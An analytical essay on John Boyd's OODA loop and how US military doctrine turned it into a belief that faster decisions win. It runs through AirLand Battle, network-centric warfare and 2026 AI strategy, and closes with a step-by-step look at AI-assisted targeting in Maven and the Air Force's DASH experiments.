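# The OODA loop in American and Chinese military thinking, and the race for faster decisions

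## What did John Boyd mean by the OODA loop?

The OODA loop is a model of how people and organisations make decisions in conflict. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, and the sequence is a loop because every action changes what there is to observe next. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, developed the idea between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, first for pilots in a dogfight and then for armies. American officers have used it ever since to explain how a quick force can beat a strong one. Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have also adopted it.

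Much of the interest centres on the decision cycle, the time a person, headquarters or machine takes to act on something after noticing it. Both countries want to shorten theirs. Whether that is safe is partly a matter of crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis has a strong reason to strike first. Boyd's own subject was slightly different. He wanted to know how a mind, or a group of minds, keeps up with a changing situation while making it impossible for an opponent to do the same.

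### From dogfights to slides

Boyd joined the Air Force in 1951 and flew in Korea briefly at the end of the war. He then spent six years studying and teaching aerial tactics at the Fighter Weapons School in Nevada, where he had a standing forty-dollar bet that he could start with any challenger behind him and reverse their positions within forty seconds. He wrote the first manual on air combat between jets. Later, working with the mathematician Tom Christie and using a lot of computer time without permission, he compared American and Soviet fighters and found the Soviet ones more manoeuvrable. He then helped design the F-15 and F-16. Grant Hammond, a biographer and open admirer, gives this account in the introduction to the printed briefings, Boyd (2018), *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*.

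Those briefings are nearly the only source for what Boyd meant. After retiring in 1975, he put his ideas into slide talks, which he gave nearly 1,500 times and never stopped revising; Hammond has seen nineteen versions. The historian Hankins (2018) notes that Boyd became one of the most cited officers in the Air Force's history while publishing almost nothing, and that the service's officers tend either to love or to hate him. The slides are terse, full of dashes and private vocabulary, and Boyd intended to explain them aloud, so any exact account of his meaning is partly inference.

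The idea began with aircraft tests in the 1970s, when the Air Force flew two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17, against each other. Boyd concluded that the pilot who can switch from one manoeuvre to another faster than the opponent wins, and he called such switches "fast transients". In his slides, he then generalised the lesson. The side that wants to win should keep up "a faster tempo or rhythm" than its opponent or, preferably, get inside the opponent's cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action. The next slide's short list of examples includes the American F-86 against the Soviet-built MiG-15 in Korea, the German defeat of France in 1940 and an Israeli raid in 1976. The slides start from a question about what kind of fighter to build, although Hammond treats the briefings as an outgrowth of what Boyd learned over Korea, and no doubt that experience mattered.

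The loop also had a philosophical root in Boyd's essay "Destruction and Creation". Slightly East of New (2010), a website run by his associate Chet Richards, dates the essay to September 1976, a month after his briefing on air combat. In the essay, Boyd argued that people act on mental pictures of the world, and that these pictures stop fitting as the world changes. In his view, refining an old picture from within only makes the mismatch worse. People have to break several old pictures into parts ("destructive deduction") and then join parts from different pictures into something new ("creative induction"). A later briefing illustrates this with a snowmobile, built by combining the skis from a ski slope, the outboard motor from a boat, the handlebars from a bicycle and the rubber treads from a toy tank, and discarding the rest.

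Boyd appealed to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and the second law of thermodynamics to prove that a general's beliefs become outdated. These results are about formal arithmetic, particles and closed physical systems, so they do not show this, though the claim is plausible enough without them.

In "Patterns of Conflict", the longest of the briefings, Boyd applied these ideas to military history. He read backwards from the German armoured campaigns of the Second World War to the trench assaults of 1918 and eventually to Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on strategy. In these cases he saw commanders who won by surprise, deception and rapid shifts of effort, sometimes against larger forces, and he described them in the terms he had first used for fighter aircraft.

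### The four steps in a dogfight

Suppose a pilot has an enemy fighter coming up fast from behind.

The pilot first observes: a glimpse of the other aircraft, its distance, how quickly it is closing. (Boyd's early word for this step was "sensing", until he noticed that it would give him a SODA loop.)

Then the pilot orients, which means interpreting the glimpse. The pilot judges that an attacker moving that fast will have trouble following a sudden tight turn, and that their own aircraft can lose and regain speed quickly. This judgement draws on training, earlier fights and knowledge of the enemy's habits, so a novice who saw the same attacker might recognise only the danger.

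The pilot decides to brake and turn hard instead of diving away. Boyd's diagram also labels a decision a "hypothesis", which here is that the attacker will overshoot. The action, the turn itself, is the "test". If the attacker flies past, the pilot is now behind the attacker. If not, the pilot has learned something about the attacker but must start the loop again from a worse position.

Among other qualities, Boyd wanted a fighter to have a "buttonhook" turn, abrupt enough to make an attacker overshoot or to keep the fighter inside a defender's turn.

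### The diagram of 1995

Boyd used the phrase "OODA loop" for nearly twenty years before he drew a diagram of it. Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025) counts 319 slides before his last briefing. The phrase stands by itself on only five of them, and Boyd doesn't define it on any. Almost everywhere else it appears with the word "inside", as in operating inside an opponent's loops. Early in 1995, Richards received a pencil sketch from Boyd in the post, with a request to turn it into a computer graphic. The two men argued for months, mostly about arrows, and the finished diagram went into "The Essence of Winning and Losing", a briefing of four slides.

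The finished drawing still runs from left to right through observation, orientation, decision and action, but a good deal more is going on in it. On the corrected page that Air University Press issued after a printing error had cut the picture short, observation takes in unfolding circumstances, outside information and the results of one's own dealings with the environment. Orientation is a cluster of five things:

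- genetic heritage
- cultural traditions
- previous experiences
- new information
- analysis and synthesis, the breaking apart and rejoining of ideas that Boyd had described in 1976

Boyd worried for some time over which of these could influence which, and whether an arrow could run from experience to genetic heritage. In the end he connected them all to each other.

Two kinds of path complicate the sequence. Feedback lines run from decision and action back to observation, so a person can reconsider a choice before carrying it out and learn from the result afterwards. Other lines, labelled "implicit guidance and control", run straight from orientation to observation and to action, as Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* points out. The line to action bypasses decision. A pilot who has practised the braking turn hundreds of times begins it almost as soon as the attacker comes into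 view, without comparing it with a dive. The line to observation means that the same practice also guides where the pilot looks.

The fastest way through the loop in Boyd's drawing skips a step, which only training makes possible. Boyd called the stock of such trained responses an "implicit repertoire". Slightly East of New argues that the whole briefing is about how to choose this repertoire, since no one has time to practise everything. When something unfamiliar happens, a fighter has no trained response and must form a new picture of the situation, state a hypothesis and test it, which is slower. An opponent who can keep producing unfamiliar situations therefore prevents the fighter from using the faster route.

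In "Organic Design for Command and Control" (1987), Boyd called the second step, orientation, "the most important part of the OODA loop" and "the Schwerpunkt", the German military term for the focus of the main effort. He argued that orientation governs how people observe, decide and act, and that the loops they go through now shape their later orientation. Someone with a faulty picture of the situation looks in the wrong places and considers the wrong options, even if they choose well among them.

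In the same briefing, Boyd extends the point to groups. Command and control means the people, procedures and networks by which commanders direct forces, and Boyd thought American command and control was failing. He cited the evacuation of Saigon, the 1980 attempt to rescue hostages from Iran, and two large exercises that had gone badly. He complained that the official response was more sensors, computers, satellites and communications. He proposed instead to put people through the same varied situations together until they formed similar mental pictures and could act together with little communication. By the end of the briefing, he no longer liked its title and wanted to replace "command and control" with "appreciation and leadership".

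Boyd observed that every level of an army, from the platoon to the theatre of war, has its own cycle, and that the cycle lengthens as a commander tries to control more events in more detail. A platoon that has to wait for headquarters can move no faster than headquarters does. He described the German solution as a sort of contract in which the superior says what to achieve and the subordinate decides how. Small units could then keep their own quick rhythm within the slower rhythm of the campaign. Boyd took from the German general Günther Blumentritt the idea that this requires officers with the same long training and the same way of thinking.

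### Getting inside an opponent's loop

Boyd's favourite phrase sounds like a metaphor, but one can spell out the mechanism.

Suppose one pilot, Blue, needs two seconds to go from noticing something to acting on it, and an opponent, Red, needs three. Blue starts a new manoeuvre every two seconds. Red responds to the first one three seconds after it begins, when Blue is already a second into the next, so even a perfect response to the first manoeuvre comes too late.

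If Red looked afresh after each response and still took three seconds each time, Red would always be one or two manoeuvres late, but never more. A difference in speed alone therefore gives Blue a steady advantage, but does not produce the collapse that Boyd talked about.

The rest comes from how being late affects Red. Red's response fails, and Red cannot tell why, because its picture of the situation seemed sound. It becomes less sure of its next observation and hesitates. If the second response takes four seconds and the third takes five, Red falls one manoeuvre behind, then two, then three. In "The Strategic Game of ? and ?" (the question marks are his), Boyd wrote that the opponent's mental images become distorted. This disrupts the opponent's manoeuvres, which overloads its capacity to adapt, until it can no longer carry on. Elsewhere he predicted that a side in this state would "over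 and under react", alternately panicking at harmless events and neglecting dangerous ones.

Speed matters only relative to the opponent's, so "tempo" here means the pace of one side's actions compared with the other's. A side can gain tempo by acting faster or by slowing its opponent. Boyd's shorthand was "Compress own time and stretch-out adversary time", and much of his advice is about the second of these. He defined ambiguity as a set of competing impressions of what may be happening, and deception as an impression of something that is not happening. Both lengthen the opponent's loop at the orientation step without requiring the side using them to move faster. To get inside an adversary's loops, he advised being "more subtle, more indistinct, more irregular, and quicker" while seeming to be none of these, and only the last of the four qualities is about speed.

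One of Boyd's best examples is the German infantry attacks of 1918, which moved at walking pace. Assault squads attacked Allied trenches behind a short, violent bombardment that kept the defenders' heads down, while smoke and gas hid the ground. Small groups with no regular line or spacing slipped through whatever gaps they found. By Boyd's account, the defenders could not form a picture of the attack, and the attackers seemed to appear from nowhere, in front and behind at once. He also noted that the method worked for platoons and battalions but failed for armies, because the leading troops wore out, supplies could not keep up, and the German command sent its reserves against the positions that were still holding out.

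The Mongols were outnumbered, but they moved fast in widely separated columns and used propaganda and calculated terror, which convinced their enemies that they were everywhere. Boyd counted this as operating inside the enemy's loops, though much of the effect came from rumour.

Boyd also warned that a side with variety and rapidity but without harmony and initiative falls into confusion and finally chaos. A table in "Patterns of Conflict" lists twelve successful blitzkrieg-style campaigns beside five failures, including the German offensives in Russia in the summer of 1943 and in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. Boyd saw a weakness in this kind of attack because it is hard to stay both fast and coherent while repeatedly shifting strength from one place to another at speed. Hammond interprets Boyd's "rapidity" as including the judgement of when to slow down.

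### The four-box version

Most people know the OODA loop as a diagram of four boxes or arrows in a circle. In this version, each side goes through the cycle, and whichever finishes first wins. Hammond objects that Boyd never drew this diagram and that it grossly oversimplifies his ideas.

According to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, Boyd was still describing a linear, four-step process in 1989, when he had been using the phrase for well over a decade. His earliest slides on the loop explicitly recommend a faster tempo, so people who left a briefing believing they had to be quicker had heard him correctly. But the common circular diagram leaves out the lines that bypass decision, and it reduces orientation to one of four steps without showing what happens within it. It usually leaves out the opponent as well.

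Without those, the loop starts to look like a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. Kill chains are worth shortening, and engineers can time them and buy equipment that speeds up each step, but there is no comparable way to measure whether a headquarters has understood what it is looking at.

Deciding faster can help the enemy if the decision is based on false information. On the four-box version, a headquarters that takes ten minutes from report to order should beat one that takes twenty. But if the slower headquarters has spent the previous day setting out dummy tanks and sending false radio traffic, and the faster one believes it, the faster one will commit its reserves to the wrong valley ten minutes sooner than it would have at its opponent's pace.

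## How did the loop become an American belief that the faster side wins?

After Vietnam, the US Army turned back to Europe, where Warsaw Pact forces outnumbered NATO's. In 1976, General William DePuy, who ran the Army's new training and doctrine command, published a manual that relied on "active defense". Units would fall back in good order and fire accurately on overextended Soviet tank formations. Critics inside and outside the Army soon attacked the idea. Holm (2021), in *An Alternate Portrait of Ruin*, finds it odd that the 1973 Arab-Israeli war influenced the manual, since Israel won largely through fast, decentralised attacks. Boyd, then in his first year of retirement, was just starting to study land warfare.

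### AirLand Battle

Six years later, the Army replaced DePuy's manual with a new edition, *Operations* (1982), which introduced a doctrine called AirLand Battle and made speed of decision an explicit aim. *Operations* argued that to hold the initiative, "we must make decisions and act more quickly than the enemy". Leaders had to do this repeatedly, so that whenever the enemy began to counter one action, another would upset the enemy's plan. The manual predicted that the enemy's responses would become piecemeal and eventually fail, much as they do for the slower pilot in Boyd's account. It also proposed judging a command system mainly by whether it worked efficiently and faster than the enemy's.

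Units would gain most of this speed by not having to ask permission. The Army expected jamming to disrupt its communications and small units to fight without knowing what the rest of the force was doing. It therefore told commanders to issue "mission orders", which cover only the objective, the reason for it, any necessary limits and the available support. These orders resemble the German contract that Boyd admired.

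Suppose a battalion is ordered to hold a ridge to stop the enemy crossing a river, and its commander sees that the enemy has left the only bridge unguarded. Under a mission order, the commander can seize the bridge at once and, if the radio is dead, report it later. A commander with detailed instructions to hold the ridge would have to ask first, and by the time an answer came, the enemy might have noticed the gap.

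Much of the same team revised the manual in 1986. According to Holm, the revision changed the object of all operations from destroying the opposing force to imposing "our will upon the enemy". It also said that an attack should seem "rapid, unpredictable, violent, and disorienting" to the enemy. Both the 1982 and 1986 editions called for a pace "fast enough to prevent him from taking effective counteractions".

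### How much did the Army take from Boyd?

Boyd's followers thought the Army had taken a great deal from him. One of them, James Burton, wrote that it had thrown out its old philosophy and embraced Boyd's. Burton also described a Pentagon briefing where Major General Donald Morelli, a senior doctrine officer, presented ideas remarkably like Boyd's. By Burton's account, Morelli then went into a tirade and insisted that the ideas were original.

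Boyd and the Army were certainly in contact. Holm recounts that Huba Wass de Czege, the main author of AirLand Battle, sent drafts to Boyd and other critics and asked for their comments. Later, as the first director of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, Wass de Czege had Boyd speak there six times. Testifying to Congress in 1991, Boyd praised him for having the courage to overturn the 1976 manual.

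The manual may not have owed much to Boyd. Holm found "initiative" 68 times in the first edition and 94 times in the second, but "OODA" in neither. "Decision cycle" appears three times in the 1986 edition. Wass de Czege also disagreed with Boyd publicly at a West Point conference that Boyd attended in June 1982, two months before the manual came out. He doubted that psychological disorientation would make modern professional armies collapse so easily, and he insisted that numbers matter. He also pointed out that the idea behind the German blitzkrieg was in Sun Tzu, and that Hannibal, Genghis Khan and Napoleon had practised it without reading him. If Boyd and the Army's writers drew on the same military history, similarities between their ideas are weak evidence that he influenced the manual.

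Holm thinks AirLand Battle resembles Boyd's ideas too closely for coincidence, but finds that it lacks his more distinctive conclusions, including the loop itself. Other officers are more definite, but they disagree. Polk's *A Critique of the Boyd Theory* concludes that Boyd's message had only limited appeal outside the Marine Corps. *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, by Greenwood and Hoffman, states that Boyd influenced AirLand Battle, although the study it cites for this is Holm's more cautious one. The record supports calling Boyd one of several outsiders who argued with the doctrine's writers as they drafted it, but not calling AirLand Battle his doctrine.

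Boyd disliked synchronisation, one of its four tenets. He said initiative and agility were good and depth was harmless, but synchronisation was a disaster: "You don't synchronize human beings, you synchronize watches." The tenet was originally "concentration", but DePuy had it changed. Boyd's complaint fits his view of tempo, because a battalion that must keep in step with its neighbours may have to pass up the chance to seize an unguarded bridge. The 1986 edition partly addresses his objection by accepting that units can synchronise without explicit coordination if they all understand the commander's intent. But it also uses "synchronisation" and its variants 91 times, up from 27.

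### The Marine Corps credits Boyd by name

Nobody disputes Boyd's influence on the U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1989), a short book that Captain John Schmitt drafted under the commandant, General Alfred Gray. The book's endnotes summarise the "OODA Loop" and credit Boyd with pioneering it. They also credit him with the idea that people who know and trust each other can command with few words.

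In the book, Schmitt and Gray called speed "a weapon" and wrote that whoever decides and acts consistently faster "gains a tremendous, often decisive advantage". They advised officers that "any decision is generally better than no decision", and they considered it a failure of moral courage to delay in an emergency because information was incomplete. They also borrowed General George Patton's remark that a good plan now beats a perfect one next week.

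Other passages qualify the emphasis on speed. Speed matters relative to the enemy's, and since no force can keep up a high tempo forever, the pattern should be "fast, slow, fast again". Marines should use deception to shape what the enemy expects and then strike in some other way. The book describes the goal as an enemy who sees the situation getting worse at an ever-increasing rate and finally panics. It calls for decentralised command for the same reason as the Army's manual, but goes further and calls any equipment that allows "overcontrol of units in battle" unjustifiable.

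But the endnote that credits Boyd also simplifies his idea. It describes a "four-step mental process" in which orientation is only an estimate of the situation, and it attributes to Boyd the view that the side that completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with every round. Boyd himself was still presenting the loop that way, so the American manual that drew most clearly on his work repeated the simple version.

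Schmitt revised *Warfighting* in 1997. In the new foreword, the U.S. Marine Corps (1997) claimed that the original had strongly influenced the other services and that current naval doctrine was based on the manoeuvre warfare it described. To gain superior tempo, the Marine Corps now wanted a concept that would let it "sense and use the time-competitive rhythm of war", which requires a commander to know when to wait.

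### The Gulf War as proof

By then, many officers thought the Gulf War had settled the argument. In February 1991, an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about a hundred hours of ground fighting. Richards (2018), in *Boyd's Real OODA Loop*, reports that a former Marine commandant and a secretary of defense both credited Boyd's principles of manoeuvre warfare. The campaign resembled one of Boyd's historical examples. Marines threatened a landing from the sea while heavy armoured forces swung through the desert to the west, and many Iraqi units had little idea where the attack was coming from.

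There are plenty of other explanations. Coalition aircraft bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground offensive, with almost no opposition in the air. American tank crews could see and hit targets at ranges where Iraqi crews could do neither. The political scientist Stephen Biddle, who later studied the tank battles in detail, also blamed Iraqi mistakes. Many crews heaped loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which revealed the tanks' positions and didn't stop incoming fire. They also posted too few lookouts to get any warning. In Biddle's view, such mistakes led to severe losses against advanced weapons, and a more skilful army with Iraq's equipment would have done much better.

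Some of this still supports Boyd's ideas. Bombing headquarters and telephone exchanges slows an opponent's decisions, as he had always recommended. But this is much weaker evidence that the coalition won by deciding quickly. The coalition spent over five months assembling its forces and attacked on a date it chose. When it did need a short decision cycle, in the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, delays and faulty information spoiled much of the effort, and it won the war anyway. The coalition was better in the air, better equipped and better trained, and would probably have won at several different speeds, so we cannot tell from the war how much speed contributed.

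### From initiative to networks

During the 1990s, the loop also entered official doctrine in a more bureaucratic form. Polk found that most of the services had adopted only the four steps, as a convenient description of command and control. A 1996 joint publication had an appendix on the loop under the name "the decision cycle", according to Holm, and a 2003 Army manual mentioned the OODA cycle 24 times. A headquarters can use this version as a flow chart in which reports come in, staff process them, and orders go out. Better computers and communications would speed up a loop of this kind.

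Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser on the Joint Staff, made this case in a January 1998 article that gave the Navy's idea of "network-centric warfare" its best-known form. They promised "a much faster and more effective warfighting style" by linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that all of them shared the same picture in nearly real time. This would allow "speed of command", or acting so fast that the enemy lost one option after another, which they called "lock-out". It would also allow "self-synchronization", in which well-informed units coordinate among themselves from below.

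The idea soon became a formula. A 1999 book that Garstka co-wrote, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Network-centric warfare 21st century*, defined network-centric warfare as a way to gain combat power by "networking sensors, decision makers, and shooters to achieve shared awareness" and greater speed. In 2001 the Pentagon sent Congress a longer version. According to a summary by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, it said that a well-networked force shares information better, which improves both the information and everyone's awareness of the situation. Shared awareness then lets units coordinate themselves and increases speed of command, and these "dramatically increase mission effectiveness".

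Boyd's vocabulary is easier to document here than his ideas. In 2001, Smith noted in *Network-Centric Warfare* that advocates of the new networks promised to "get inside the enemy's OODA loop". He complained that such talk did not explain what the networks would bring to warfare or why the country should give up other capabilities to buy them.

Boyd would have questioned several links in that chain. A shared picture can still be wrong. If one scout falls for a decoy, a good network can spread the mistake to every headquarters within seconds, and their agreement will make it look more credible. Every step in the Pentagon's version also concerns how the American force handles its own information, whereas in Boyd's briefings and the Marine manual, a side gains tempo partly by confusing its opponent.

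Marine Colonel T. X. Hammes replied to Cebrowski and Garstka in *War Isn't A Rational Business*. He objected to their promise of dominance so total that an overmatched enemy would have to submit, and to the business studies they used to support it. A retailer's suppliers want the network to work, but a wartime enemy will try to jam it, feed it false reports or choose a kind of fighting in which it is little help.

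The biggest change was in where speed was supposed to come from. The Army's writers in 1982 assumed that communications would fail, so a battalion commander needed to understand the purpose of an operation well enough to carry on alone. Network-centric warfare also allowed units to act on their own initiative, but it assumed that communications would keep supplying the shared picture they relied on. If the enemy cuts the link, a unit trained to act on its commander's intent slows down a little, while one trained to act on the picture may stop altogether.

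Networks also carry information upwards, which tempts senior officers to interfere. A general with a live view of a street on the other side of the world can give orders to the platoon there, and the platoon may then start waiting for such orders even when nobody is watching. Roman, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, warned that traditional habits of centralised command would keep the military from getting the full benefit of its new information technology. The technology did not force anyone to centralise, and Cebrowski clearly wanted to decentralise command.

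The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq at first seemed to support the case for network-centric warfare. Cebrowski called the progress evident there "most encouraging" in *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a booklet that the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation published in the years after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But several years later, World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* described the promise of removing the fog of war as a persistent temptation that had influenced both doctrine and purchases of new equipment, such as the Navy's Littoral Combat Ship.

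### Decision advantage

The slogan "network-centric warfare" went out of fashion, but the link it made between information and speed survived under other names. In the late 2010s, Secretary of Defense James Mattis and General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, often spoke of the "speed of relevance". Both men considered it fundamental to gaining a competitive advantage, according to the journal The Strategy Bridge. Taken literally, the phrase requires only that a decision arrive while it can still make a difference.

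Air Force officers stated the belief more bluntly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fastest Wins* quotes Brigadier General Kevin Kennedy telling a conference, "The fastest OODA loop wins." He was discussing a command system that would join operations in air, space and cyberspace. Kennedy was citing a paper by another Air Force general and her co-author, so the phrase was already in use in the service. In March 2022, the Pentagon published a strategy for connecting all the services in this way. It sought information advantage "at the speed of relevance" and reduced the loop's four steps to three: "sense, make sense, and act".

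The goal is now usually called "decision advantage", the ability to understand and decide both better and sooner than an opponent. In principle this restores the missing half of Boyd's argument, because it covers the quality of a decision as well as its timing. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) start from Boyd's loop and try to explain how quality and timing fit together. In the essay, which the National Defense University published without adopting its views as policy, they argue that a decision needs accurate information and must still fit the situation when somebody carries it out. A headquarters that works from a single snapshot may act on outdated information, but if it keeps checking, it may miss its chance to act.

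In practice, speed is easier to measure, and senior officers tend to talk about it first. When General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2019 to 2023, was asked where AI ranked among the things that have transformed war, he immediately brought up the loop. He said that going through it faster than an opponent "often times not always but often times gives you a decisive Advantage", in remarks printed by OODA Loop, a website named after Boyd's model. He added that AI could absorb huge amounts of complex information and help people decide, and that in theory one could program computers to decide for themselves, which would be "a whole new world".

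The Marine manual has a qualifier similar to "not always" in "often decisive", but Kennedy's version has none. Milley's examples show why the qualifier matters. He mentioned Napoleon and the German blitzkrieg, but Napoleon and Germany both lost their wars after a string of rapid victories. Napoleon, he said, would wake at two in the morning to issue orders and have his marshals on the move before the British were up.

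### "Speed wins"

The main American strategy document of 2026 no longer includes this hedge. On January 9, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. One heading is "Speed Wins". Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to "measure and manage cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables".

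Two other memoranda went out on the same day, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, treats the three as a single "wartime-speed" programme. Hegseth repeated the slogan in a speech at the rocket company SpaceX, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, went further, saying, "Speed defines victory in the AI era," according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

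Hegseth mentions neither Boyd nor the loop, and much of the speed in the memo is about how fast the department buys and installs software rather than how fast it makes decisions in battle. He wants the newest commercial AI models in military hands within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law, and the memo lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI or autonomous systems will have their funding reviewed.

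Other parts of the memo do concern the decision cycle. It orders seven projects to report monthly on how quickly they deploy and on their "operational cycle-time". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, has the goal of "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Hegseth also wants developers to collect user feedback within days and send updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This last aim is perhaps the memo's closest to Boyd, since it defines speed relative to an opponent and ties it to learning.

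Hegseth went on to say that the department has to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment". Among AI researchers, it means getting a system to do what its designers intend, while in a large bureaucracy it can mean getting every office to agree. It would be reasonable to tolerate some disagreement between offices for the sake of speed, but tolerating software that does not reliably do what its users want is riskier, especially if it helps to choose targets. The memo offers no evidence that delay would be worse.

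In the memo, Hegseth still favors initiative at low levels, but he is writing about the people who develop and field AI. He expects "small, accountable teams" to win out over process, much as the Army in 1982 expected a battalion commander to do better without detailed orders. The memo doesn't cover how much a junior commander in combat may decide alone, or what that commander should do when the network goes down.

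## How fast are American decision and strike cycles now?

Hegseth's order to measure cycle time doesn't specify which cycle to measure. Software can now take just seconds to propose a way to strike a target. Somebody then has to approve the strike, and a cruise missile may need most of an hour to reach the target. Officials who quote a time usually mean one of these steps, and often don't say which.

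### One strike, step by step

The American military divides the kill chain into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher drives out of a shed, and officers at an American headquarters several hundred kilometres away want to destroy it.

In Iraq and Afghanistan, analysts looked for targets like the truck by watching drone video, but there were never enough analysts to watch it all. Now a computer-vision model searches the video and puts a yellow box around anything that looks like a launcher. The box appears on the screen of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The think tank's guide draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, the company that builds the system. An analyst then confirms or rejects the model's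 label. The models need this check. In Pentagon data from 2024 that Military Times reported, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. The models have presumably improved since.

Fixing the truck means establishing exactly what and where it is. The analyst compares the video with radar images, intercepted signals and written reports, which used to be in separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts all this data on one map, and in 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Software probably saves the most time at this step, though a person still has to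 judge whether the truck is carrying missiles or water pipes.

The headquarters must keep track of the truck while deciding whether to strike it. Software can follow the truck from one video frame to the next, but someone must decide whether to take the drone off its other work, and if the truck disappears into a tunnel, the team may have to start again. Buildings don't need tracking, although their use may change.

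In the targeting step, staff choose a weapon and get permission to use it. Maven ranks the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike. Then staff estimate the likely harm to civilians, a lawyer reviews the strike and a commander approves or refuses it. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British doctrine, a legal adviser answers whether the force could lawfully strike the target, and a policy adviser answers whether it should. No fixed rule settles the policy question, since a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a neighbouring country hostile. The whole step can take minutes or weeks, depending largely on how much the staff prepared.

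The user can send the order to engage from the same screen. After that, most of the delay is the weapon's travel time. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about the speed of an airliner and takes about forty minutes to cover 600 kilometres, so software can shorten this delay only by finding a closer weapon.

Assessing a strike's result means looking at the target again. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that commanders now get new satellite images within minutes instead of hours, with objects already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). A burnt-out truck is easy to recognise in such an image, but finding out who was in the house beside it takes much longer.

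### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The example assumes that the drone, the headquarters and the missile can exchange data. Often they can't, because the services bought their equipment separately. Since 2019, the Pentagon has been trying to connect this equipment through a project called Joint All-Domain Command and Control. An Army battery could then fire at a ship that an Air Force plane had spotted, without anyone copying coordinates from one screen to another. The project was behind the Pentagon's 2022 strategy, and it revives the idea of network-centric warfare with better software.

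The office in charge describes it as a series of connected capabilities rather than a single system, which makes it hard to say when it will be finished. In April 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. The services were duplicating one another's efforts, and restrictive rules on data hindered the work.

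Maven has become the closest thing to a working version. It began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage. According to a Lawfare review of *Project Maven*, a history by the journalist Katrina Manson, special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

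In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for fiscal year 2027. Some NATO allies also use Maven, and the American command in Europe is building its new shared map of the battlefield on it. Stanley's May testimony to a House subcommittee, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), put the number of users at over 50,000. Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months would imply about 80,000 by then, so the company may be overstating Maven's growth.

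Maven also includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. Staff can use such a model to search and summarise documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections, or draft possible courses of action. Used this way, it is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or proposes actions while a human formally decides. An anonymous official told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. No published trial supports this estimate.

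### Racing software against staff officers

The Air Force has published better figures, but for a narrower task. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), it compared how well people and software produced "courses of action", or outline plans for dealing with a military problem.

In the second experiment, DASH-2, planners had to match a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons assigned to them. People using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* calls this roughly 400 times faster, which is correct for the time per plan. But Major General Robert Claude, who gave the figures at a conference, added that not all of the software's plans were fully viable. The War Zone's *Air Force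 AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted that he was noticeably less enthusiastic than the Air Force's press release of a few days earlier.

In that release, which Air University carries, the Air Force said that the software was about as accurate as people and that two companies' tools had each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than a commander could read. One algorithm's recommendations were valid only 70 percent of the time before a possible fix. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be invalid, and a person or another program would have to identify them.

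At DASH-3, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, the Air Force gave the same hypothetical problems to software tools from six companies and to military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. People took about 19 minutes to produce a course of action, and evaluators considered 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 percent, according to the Air Force's own report from Nellis Air Force Base.

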